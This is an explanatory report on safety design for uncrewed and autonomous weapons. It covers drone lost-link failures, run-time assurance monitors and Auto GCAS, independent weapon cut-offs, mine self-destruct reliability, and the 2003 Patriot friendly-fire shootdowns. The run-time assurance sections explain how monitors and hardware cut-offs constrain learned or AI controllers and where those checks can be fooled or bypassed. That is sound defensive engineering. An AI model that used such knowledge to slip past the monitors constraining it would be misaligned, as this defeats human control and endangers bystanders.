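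The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on interviews by Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and it abandoned the routine and kept flying.

If that account is right, the failure happened while the link was somewhere between working and dead, the two conditions designers usually plan for. A single message was enough to cancel the return but did not restore the crew's control. A safer design would cancel the return only after the aircraft and the station had exchanged messages for several seconds and an operator had confirmed taking over.

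The crew restored the link and regained control by switching to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter to land at nearby Webster Field. The Fire Scout's transponder had signalled its loss of communications to air traffic controllers, and the Navy had stayed in touch with the FAA throughout. Nobody reported a conflict with a crewed aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. The second station and the transponder helped because they did not depend on the routine that had failed.

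The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, according to *Drone entered restricted DC airspace* (2010), which summarised reports in the New York Times and Navy Times. It also imposed operating restrictions and wrote a software change. The Navy had hoped to resume flying in early September, but FlightGlobal reports that flights resumed on 10 October.

The Navy noted at the time that the MQ-8B fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours were weak evidence that the aircraft had no faults of this kind, which appear only when a message arrives at a particular moment. Testers have to provoke such faults on purpose, for example by cutting and restoring a simulated link at thousands of points in the sequence.

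### The Shadow that reached Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound Army reconnaissance drone, and lost contact with it almost immediately. Its software should have returned it to the launch site or taken another preset action, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). After a search found nothing, the Army concluded that the drone had probably crashed and broken up in the area, Army Times reported. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, 623 miles away. It was missing a wing, but nobody had been hurt.

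Fortune (2017) gave the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles and noted that it must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges. But the drone could stay up for eight or nine hours, according to the Associated Press (2017). Flying 623 miles in nine hours requires an average speed of only 69 mph, and The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) pointed to strong tailwinds over Colorado. The 77-mile figure was therefore probably the maximum distance at which a crew could control the drone, but planning for a runaway aircraft has to use the distance it can fly.

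After the wreck was found, KGUN 9's *Fort Huachuca finds missing drone in Colorado* reported that the Army was still investigating why the drone had lost its link. The lost-link routine may never have started, or it may have run with a wrong position or a faulty control. Either way, no final action ended the flight while the drone was still close to its base. A timer that shut down the engine after 30 minutes without a link would have brought the drone down within about 35 miles at that average speed, though perhaps onto ground that nobody had checked for people.

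The failed search also showed that predicting an aircraft's position from its plan works only if the aircraft follows the plan. Soldiers looked for the Shadow in Arizona, but it had flown to Colorado. In The Register's article, Scharre compared the drone with a soldier lost at Fort Huachuca, who would not keep walking to Colorado. A drone lacks that common sense, so it needs an independent check that makes it stop when it is lost.

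### Why no single action is safe

The table shows how the usual actions apply to four machines. NATO's two standards are written for fixed-wing aircraft, so the entries for the boat, the ground vehicle and the munition are engineering judgements.

| Situation | Stop or end the run | Return | Continue | Usually the least harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over a city | Falls on people below | May cross more of the city | May leave the city, or may fly on until the fuel runs out | Follow a stored route to open ground or water and come down there |
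| Boat in a shipping lane | Drifts in the path of ships that cannot turn quickly | Crosses the traffic again | Keeps a predictable course with nobody watching | Slow down, leave the lane using onboard collision avoidance, then hold position |
| Ground vehicle among troops | May block a road or strand people under fire | May reverse into soldiers behind it | May run people over | Brake at once and let someone nearby move it |
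| Munition in its final dive | Cannot stop in the air | Usually lacks the height or power | Hits whatever is now at the target | Continue if the approval is seconds old and the target is unchanged; otherwise steer to a checked empty point |

How long a system can acceptably wait before responding to lost contact also varies. A boat moving at 10 m/s travels 600 m in a minute, which may be tolerable in open water but not in a crowded strait. A supply vehicle moving at 5 m/s among soldiers should begin braking within about a second. Stopping suits the vehicle far better than the boat, because a boat without power drifts with the wind and current. During American tests in 2025, drone boats stopped at sea and other vessels had to avoid them.

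The munition has no time to wait for the link to return. If it dives at 100 m/s from 400 m away, it hits in four seconds. Planners therefore have to decide before launch whether it should continue or break off if the link drops during the dive. Hills and buildings often block the signal as a munition nears the ground, so a weapon that broke off at every interruption would miss many legitimate targets. It would also carry a live warhead towards a place that nobody had looked at. But if every attack continues, the operator cannot call one off after the link drops, which was the drawback of the earlier Switchblade 600.

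The compromise in the table depends on the munition checking how old the last approval is and whether its camera is still tracking the same object. The munition cannot check whether the operator would still approve. To steer away, it also needs enough height and a place chosen beforehand, and its warhead should disarm on the way. NATO's standard for larger drones doesn't apply here because its definition of a drone excludes guided weapons and other single-use devices.

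### Movement and weapons need separate decisions

After the 2010 flight, the Navy awarded a $17 million contract to arm the Fire Scout with a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy grounds Fire Scout helicopter drones after 2 crashes*. Had an armed Fire Scout flown the same course, both where it was going and whether it could fire would have mattered. Using a single lost-contact mode to control both movement and weapons creates avoidable danger. A system set to "return home" may come back with a weapon still ready to fire, and one set to "continue the mission" may keep attacking as well as flying.

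The first edition of NATO's standard for larger drones did not cover the carriage and release of weapons. Neither does the third, according to *Certified Category UAS*, a chapter of the Australian Defence Aviation Safety Authority's design manual. The chapter fills part of the gap by telling designers to consider the need for weapons to move to a predetermined safe state when the link is lost, extra interlocks against accidental release, ways to prevent corrupted messages from arming a weapon, and a means of making an armed weapon safe despite link problems. These are points to consider, not firm rules. The chapter's broader essential requirement is that the safety programme for an armed drone must account for the lack of a pilot on board.

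Separating the two decisions lets each have its own timing. Blocking new attacks costs little if the link returns two seconds later, because the operator can simply authorise the weapon again. Turning the aircraft round costs much more. A designer can therefore block attacks almost immediately and still give the link time to recover before changing course. For an armed surveillance drone, a plan might look like this:

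| Time since the last good message | Movement | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Stay on the planned route | Block any new attack |
| 5 seconds | Circle in a checked area | Keep the block; handle a weapon already released by its own plan |
| 45 seconds | Follow the stored route | Make remaining weapons unable to fire or detonate |
| Fuel limit | Come down at the chosen site | Keep weapons safe and warn the recovery team |
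| Link restored | Wait for the operator to confirm a route | Keep the block until the operator has seen a current picture and authorised the weapon again |

The plan delays the third weapons step because crews may be unable to rearm some weapons in flight, so triggering the step by mistake would waste them. The rule in the last row stops a drone from resuming an attack under an approval that went out of date while the link was down.

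Defensive guns need an exception to any rule that weapons lock when they lose contact. If a ship's gun locked a second after losing contact with a distant headquarters, the crew could be left exposed to missiles. The gun may keep firing if a supervisor is on board, but designers need a stronger reason to let a gun on an uncrewed boat fire without a link.

A system's weapons affect where it should go, even when they are locked. A locked missile is still dangerous in a fire or in the wrong hands, so an armed drone may have to skip a convenient landing field beside a village and fly to a more distant site that soldiers can guard.

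### Should return to base be the default?

Returning brings the aircraft closer to the antenna and, if it lands, to people who can inspect it and make its weapons safe. It also gives air traffic controllers one behaviour to expect. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project with the research organisation MITRE, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made lost aircraft harder to predict. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, has since published civil guidance called DO-400 to set a common method for handling lost links. Unmanned Airspace reported that DO-400 becomes official guidance only if the FAA adopts it.

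For an unarmed drone in peacetime, with a clear corridor home and enough fuel, these advantages make return a good default. Return becomes harder to justify when any of those conditions fails. The straight route home may cross a town or a mountain that the drone avoided on the way out. Over a battlefield, an unresponsive aircraft heading for friendly positions may look like an attack, and its own side may shoot at it. An enemy can also find the base by tracking the drone. A drone launched from a ship may return to its launch point after the ship has moved away.

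Aircraft can be predictable without all doing the same thing. Controllers need to know what a particular aircraft will do, and they can know that just as well if the agreed plan is to circle or fly to an empty site. In NATO's examples, flying towards home is only one of three options, and it is meant to regain the link.

It is better for planners to choose a default action for each leg of the mission. They should consider return first and give a written reason for choosing anything else. This takes more preparation, and a planner in a hurry may copy settings from an earlier mission, so the software should block the launch if the stored route crosses a prohibited area or needs more fuel than the aircraft will have.

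The strongest objection to relying on a programmed return is that it can fail when needed. The Fire Scout did not follow its programmed return, and in 2009 an American fighter shot down an MQ-9 over Afghanistan that had also failed to follow its lost-link procedure. Whatever the first action is, the aircraft needs another way to end the flight that does not rely on the same software. NATO's larger-drone standard requires emergency recovery equipment to draw any electricity it needs from the most reliable supply on board and to switch to the battery if the main generators fail. The equipment must also be protected against accidental activation, which could bring the aircraft down over a city.

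## How can a system stop itself when it leaves its limits?

A drone can fly out of its permitted area or attack more targets than its commander allowed while its link still works. Its lost-link plan will not start in that case, and the operator may notice too late or not at all. The drone therefore needs an onboard means of detecting the departure and responding to it. Engineers use a run-time monitor for this, a separate and simpler component that checks the system during operation and overrides it when it nears or leaves its limits. They call the general method run-time assurance.

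### The parts and the switching rule

Run-time assurance uses two controllers. A complex one flies the mission and may be a neural network that nobody can test exhaustively. A simple backup performs one maneuver, such as turning away and circling. A monitor tracks position, speed and heading, and a switch selects which controller moves the rudder and flaps. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 publication by Sha.

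Engineers then have to prove only that the backup, monitor and switch work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes. This is useful for military software that changes often. The paper adds that the method should increase confidence in a system, and that the main controller still needs its own testing.

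The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but it cannot stop in time.

Let A be the set of allowed states, where a state includes speed and heading as well as position. A state x is recoverable if the backup, taking over at x, would keep the machine inside A from then on. The set of recoverable states is

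S = { x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }

where φ(t, x) is the state that the machine reaches t seconds after the backup takes over. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the switching rule in one line: predict the next state, pass on the main controller's command if that state is in S, and otherwise use the backup's command. The switch has to happen before the machine leaves S, which is usually well before it leaves A.

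A computer can simulate the backup only for a fixed period, but it can check that the path stays inside A during that period and ends in a condition that the machine can hold indefinitely. For a ground vehicle this can be a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep circling. Simulating a longer period reveals more ways to recover but makes the predictions less accurate.

### A geographic boundary, worked through

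Suppose a drone is flying at 60 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and its backup turns it away at a 30-degree bank. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is now the bank angle, so this turn has a radius of about 640 m. The drone gets one radius closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it.

The delays come on top. The position data may be one second old, the monitor may check every half-second, and rolling into the turn may cost another second and a half. In those three seconds the drone covers 180 m. If the position reading can be wrong by 100 m, the distance at which the monitor must switch is

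D = V × delay + V²/(g tan φ) + position error

or about 920 m. The table uses the same invented delay and error for three speeds.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Turn | Position error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 160 m | 100 m | 350 m |
| 60 m/s | 180 m | 640 m | 100 m | 920 m |
| 100 m/s | 300 m | 1,770 m | 100 m | 2,170 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled during the delay but quadruples the distance needed to turn. If the monitor acted only when the 60 m/s drone reached the boundary, the drone would go about 820 m past it. A 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary adds roughly 200 m to the switching distance, because the drone drifts throughout the turn, which takes about 17 seconds.

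The margin the drone needs also depends on its angle of approach. If its track meets the boundary at 30 degrees, the drone can wait until it is about 275 m away, provided it turns in the shorter direction. Turning the other way would carry it almost 1.2 km towards the boundary. A fixed margin of 920 m is easy to check but closes off airspace that the drone could often use safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for fixed approximations of the recoverable set, which need little computing power but are conservative.

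If the main controller took over again as soon as the drone was back inside S, the two controllers could alternate several times a second at the boundary. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup active until the drone meets a separate release condition. For an armed drone, that condition could include an operator's confirmation.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a smoother version on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified to test autonomy. Their software mixes the two sets of commands, with the backup's share rising from close to zero far from a limit to 100% at the limit. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter.

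During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. However, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to each corrected command, so a safety margin has to cover that lag. Their model of the aircraft also left out wind. Fourteen successes are encouraging but few. Even if the trials were independent, a system that failed almost one time in five would still pass all 14 about 5% of the time.

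### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014 to keep pilots from flying into the ground. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control and flies the recovery.

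In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides by the NASA project manager, ranks "do no harm" as the first design priority, not impeding the pilot's mission second and preventing collisions third. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem that it depends on has failed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots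 to switch the system off.

The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery could start. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts after that point does not count as a nuisance. Skoog prefers to measure the margin in time rather than distance because time accounts for speed and dive angle. A height of 300 m is ample in a shallow descent but may be too little to recover from a steep dive.

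Skoog lists more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years of testing on an experimental F-16. A later programme added over 1,600 in 141 flight hours. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports no nuisance activations on the final low-level flight.

The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since 2014 (*Auto GCAS*). The head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

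Counting a "save" requires a judgement about what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves on the F-22 fighter, while Lockheed Martin confirmed one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alarm and the pilot pulled up himself. The F-22 uses a simpler version of the software, with a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and it recorded too little data for Lockheed Martin's usual analysis.

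The F-16 cases are more convincing, but there seems to be no public rate of nuisance activations in everyday service. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions adjustments since 2010 to reduce the potential for them but gives no rate. The system also covers only one hazard. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL has developed a combined system but says the aircraft lack a suitable data link for it.

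Some of these choices would be wrong for an uncrewed weapon. When Auto GCAS loses data it needs, it stops intervening and leaves the pilot to fly. An armed drone has no pilot on board, so a failure of its monitor should block the weapon and start the backup. The tolerance for false alarms should also depend on the weapon. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly because passengers can always take the stairs. Most attack drones can also tolerate more false alarms than Auto GCAS, since a needlessly blocked attack usually means a missed target, while a wrong attack may kill bystanders. A gun defending a ship against missiles needs a low rate of false alarms, as Auto GCAS does, because a needless block could let a missile hit the ship.

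### What a monitor can check

Of the limits that the GGE on LAWS suggested, a monitor can check area, time and number of engagements much better than target type.

| Limit | How a monitor can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Compare the measured position with a stored boundary | A false position inside the boundary passes the check |
| Time | Count seconds since launch on its own clock | The clock or its power supply can fail |
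| Number of engagements | Count firing pulses at the weapon | It counts shots, whatever they hit |
| Target type | Compare the classifier's answer with other sensor data | The other data may support the same mistake |

An engineer can write limits on area, time and number of engagements as inequalities, such as "distance to the boundary is at least zero", because all three are measurable. A limit on target type is harder to write this way because no single measurement separates army trucks from civilian ones. A monitor can test whether an object has roughly the right length, speed and heat, and whether the camera has followed the same object throughout. But a bus carrying schoolchildren may pass all these tests and be mistaken for a troop carrier.

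Adding a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. *GURU* notes that the main common-cause concern in the nuclear industry is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For a weapon, this could mean checking a camera-based classifier against radar, or at least training the second classifier on separately collected images. A classifier's confidence score is a poor substitute for a second classifier, because it can be high when the answer is wrong.

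For a classification error, there is also no corrective action equivalent to turning away from the boundary. Once the munition has hit the wrong vehicle, no backup can return the system to an allowed state. Limits that the monitor can check still reduce the damage. If the monitor permits only one engagement, in an empty valley and within ten minutes, a faulty classifier can cause at most one mistaken strike, which probably won't hit a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

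### Monitoring learned controllers

Recent research on learned controllers mostly keeps the Simplex design. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a learned controller may propose actions only while the monitor finds the safety conditions satisfied. The backup does not need to perform as well as the learned controller. *GURU* extends the pattern to a hierarchy in which learned agents handle the ambitious tasks, validated algorithms serve as backups and a rules engine chooses between the two.

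*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a statistical alarm that warns test pilots before a safety violation. These pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres before engineers fully understand how the aircraft handles, so nobody can specify the recoverable set exactly. The researchers calibrate the alarm beforehand on many simulated flights, using conformal prediction, which sets the alarm's threshold from its errors on known examples. A designer might choose a threshold that misses no more than 5% of violations.

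That guarantee depends on real flights resembling the simulated ones. The assumption is reasonable on a test range but weak in combat, where an enemy tries to create situations the designers did not simulate. The alarm also relies on a pilot to respond, so it could not be the only safeguard on an uncrewed weapon.

AI pilots have moved on to harder tasks. Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the X-62 had used infrared data to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38 jet. Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the same aircraft, but in their tests it corrected a human's commands. The filter's mathematical guarantee holds whatever the main controller commands, but it also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. A human pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but an AI pilot may find manoeuvres for which nobody has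 checked the model.

### A weapon cut-off that does not need the controller

A weapon should have a cut-off that stops it from firing outside its limits, and this should be a separate physical device that works whatever the controller does. The simplest alternative is to instruct the controller not to fire outside the limits, but this works only if the controller receives the instruction, applies it as its designers intended and gives it priority over its other goals. The instruction is useless if the controller has frozen with its output stuck on "fire", or has learned a rule that fails in fog.

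One way to build an automatic stop is to route the firing circuit's power through a relay that a spring holds open. A monitor must supply a current to keep the relay closed, and it renews that current every half-second only while the system is inside its permitted area, within its time limit and below its permitted number of shots. The controller can request a shot at any time, but the firing circuit has no power while the relay is open. If the monitor crashes or loses its own power supply, the spring opens the relay, just as a spring applies a lift's brake when the power fails.

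The monitor needs its own processor, clock and power supply, and the controller must not be able to rewrite the monitor's software or limits. The monitor should also have its own source of position data. Otherwise, a fault in a single shared receiver could send the drone off course and prevent the monitor from detecting the error.

An accident in Taiwan shows how easily several functions can end up in one computer. An F-16V disappeared off the east coast on 6 January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude. In an earlier upgrade, the mission computer had replaced the fire-control computer, the head-up display electronics and the weapons management system, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*.

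The jet did not have Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system would not have worked anyway, because it takes its data from the same computer. This is one commentator's view, not an accident finding. But modern aircraft normally combine functions in this way, because it saves space and makes upgrades easier. If a drone's weapon cut-off ran on such a unit, a fault that made the drone misbehave could also disable the cut-off.

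Testers can check that the cut-off works independently of the controller by replacing the controller with a device that sends "fire" continuously. They then move the system in and out of its limits and confirm that the firing circuit has power only inside them. This tests the worst possible controller, so the result still holds after a software update, provided that nobody has changed the cut-off.

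A separate cut-off adds weight and cost, and a fault in it can disable a weapon that soldiers need. A cut-off on the aircraft also cannot stop a munition after release, so a munition that flies for more than a few seconds needs its own cut-off in the fuze.

### Self-destruct and self-deactivation

Some weapons have to become harmless after everyone has lost track of them. The 1996 mines protocol gives a figure for how often a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism may fail, but the UN draft's deactivation clause does not. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

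The technical annex to the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* sets limits on failures of the self-destruct mechanism and back-up deactivation that scattered anti-personnel mines must have. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to other anti-personnel mines used outside marked areas. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines made before the protocol took effect, but scattered mines still needed one of the two mechanisms during that period.

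Self-destruction removes a mine's explosive, but the blast may injure anyone nearby. A deactivated mine cannot go off as designed, but it still contains explosive, and a clearance team cannot tell by looking at it whether it is still live.

### When both safeguards fail together

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct and the back-up fails in 1% of those, then 10% × 1% = 0.1% remain live, exactly one in 1,000. This holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that a mine that fails to self-destruct is no more likely than any other to have a faulty back-up.

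Suppose instead that 5% of self-destruct failures also disable the back-up, perhaps because a hard landing cracks the circuit board that both use. Out of 10,000 mines, 1,000 fail to self-destruct, and 50 of those also lose the back-up. In the other 950, the back-up fails 1% of the time, which leaves about 10 more live. In total, about 60 mines remain live, or 0.6%, which is six times the limit.

| Self-destruct fails | Back-up fails by itself | Self-destruct failures that also disable the back-up | Mines still live |
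|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | None | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.51% |
| 1.7% | 1% | 5% | 0.10% |

Making the back-up ten times more reliable barely helps, because most of the remaining failures come from the shared cause. The manufacturer has to remove that cause or make the self-destruct mechanism much more reliable.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 stays live, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 complete mines without a failure. Testing the mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials, about 30 without a failure to support the 10% figure and about 300 to support the 1% figure. But multiplying the two results is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently, and neither set of trials covers a back-up inside a mine whose self-destruct has already failed.

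The protocol's figures are design and manufacturing specifications for mines, and they do not show how mines perform after years in storage and months in mud. Parties may report on their steps to meet the technical requirements, but the protocol does not call for failure rates from the field. Without those rates, nobody can say whether mines in use meet the one-in-1,000 limit.

Armies should have part of the data, because the protocol requires them to record how many scattered mines they lay and when they should self-destruct. In a field of 2,000 mines, a clearance team would expect to find two live ones after 120 days if the design just met the limit, and about 12 if it had the shared fault described above. The team would need to examine the fuzes of the mines it found, because counting unexploded mines measures only the self-destruct mechanism.

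The same arithmetic applies to a drone whose cut-off and self-destruct timer share a battery. The safest back-up removes something the weapon needs, so the back-up does not depend on another device working. For example, in a munition with an electrical fuze, a resistor can drain the firing capacitor within minutes of the power failing, whatever state the software is in. The warhead is then much less likely to detonate, but anyone who finds it still has to treat it as live.

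## Can a human supervisor stop a weapon in time?

An automatic monitor can limit a weapon to a set area, period and number of shots, but it cannot reliably tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy missile. Armed forces usually leave that judgment to a person, who either approves each attack or watches the system and stops it when it goes wrong. Officials who approve such a system assume that the person can act before the weapon causes harm.

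The best public evidence on whether a human supervisor can stop a weapon in time comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot air-defence batteries with trained crews at the controls shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### The intervention time budget

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to notice it, understand that it is wrong, decide to intervene and give the command. The weapon then has to obey. The supervisor succeeds only if

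notice + understand + decide + command + obey < time available

The time available starts when the first sign of the error appears on the display and ends at the last moment when a command can still prevent harm. The times below are invented and assume an alert supervisor with good information.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor sees that the system has marked a new target | 5 seconds |
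| Understand | The supervisor compares its speed, height and identification with the flight plan | 20 seconds |
| Decide | The supervisor weighs a wrong attack against a missed threat | 10 seconds |
| Command | The supervisor finds and uses the right control | 3 seconds |
| Obey | The weapon receives the command and stops | 2 seconds |
| Total | | 40 seconds |

If a minute is available, this supervisor has 20 seconds to spare. A 30-second radio call to headquarters would take longer than that, and so would handling a second target. If two targets appear together and the supervisor handles them in turn, the command for the first goes out after 38 seconds and the second attack stops only after 73.

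Even with enough time, a supervisor may fail to stop a weapon, because every step has to work. Suppose supervisors notice 95% of wrong attacks, understand 80% of those they notice, and decide correctly in 90% of those they understand. Suppose also that the stop command gets through 99% of the time and the weapon responds to it 99% of the time. The supervisors would stop only 67% of wrong attacks, and a faster radio link would barely improve that figure.

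Waiting is not always safe for a supervisor. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. The supervisor of a defending battery has less time than that to decide, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor must then reach it.

### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

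The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traced the misclassification to the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

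An electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the error. When a battery sends a signal, a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition forces used both an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power. The cockpit did not necessarily display such a failure, so the crew probably had no warning. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment.

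The battery also lacked most of its communications because its own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets by itself. The crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, the Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft's IFF worked. A crew with a full picture might have worked out that the "missile" was the second friendly jet.

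The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The Ministry of Defence's summary says that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Under the invented budget above, a minute is enough for someone with good information, but this crew had little information with which to challenge the computer. Further delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

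An operator probably approved this attack, so having a person in the loop did not prevent the error. Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement. According to the MIT slides from May 2004, both shootings were believed to have happened in automatic mode. Scharre's account fits the British finding better, since the inquiry describes a crew deciding and then launching.

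US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry also listed the rules of engagement, the crew's training and a return route that took no account of where the Patriots were. The British explanation is more useful for designers because some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and a safe system has to cope when one does.

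### The restriction between the two shootings

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado loss. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later took part in its study of the shootings. A launcher on standby could not fire, so the commanders apparently expected a second look at any target before engaging it. But the batteries could leave their engagement software in automatic mode, so the computer could still select a target and decide to fire at it, and only the launcher's standby status prevented a launch.

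On 2 April, eleven days after the first shooting, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, but the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire without further approval. The director either did not know that the batteries were in this mode or forgot under pressure. The launch that followed killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

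The restriction left the batteries in automatic mode, so once someone lifted it, an order to ready the launchers was also an order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, a ready launcher would still have needed approval to fire. Commanders might have hesitated to switch modes because, as Hawley explains, ballistic-missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to handle each step. A separate "fire" control, or a display warning that a ready launcher would shoot at once, might have kept most of the speed while making the order's effect clear.

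### How well established is this account?

There is good evidence that the command centre ordered a change in the launchers' status. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, which states that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two interceptors were then launched, the same sequence Hawley gives. The summary adds that personnel violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status, but does not explain how. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the centre ordered the launch itself, which would make the firing deliberate. That appears to be a paraphrase, and the wording NBC quotes is closer to the original.

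The evidence that automatic mode turned the order into a launch is weaker. The quoted part of Central Command's summary does not mention the mode. Scharre gives nearly the same account as Hawley but cites correspondence with him, so the two count as one source. Two other sources offer some indirect support. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq was "largely automatic". Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes after the second shooting, which suggests that some crews had been using them. Hawley's account is the most detailed and is probably right, but the full Defense Science Board report is classified and its public summary does not settle the point.

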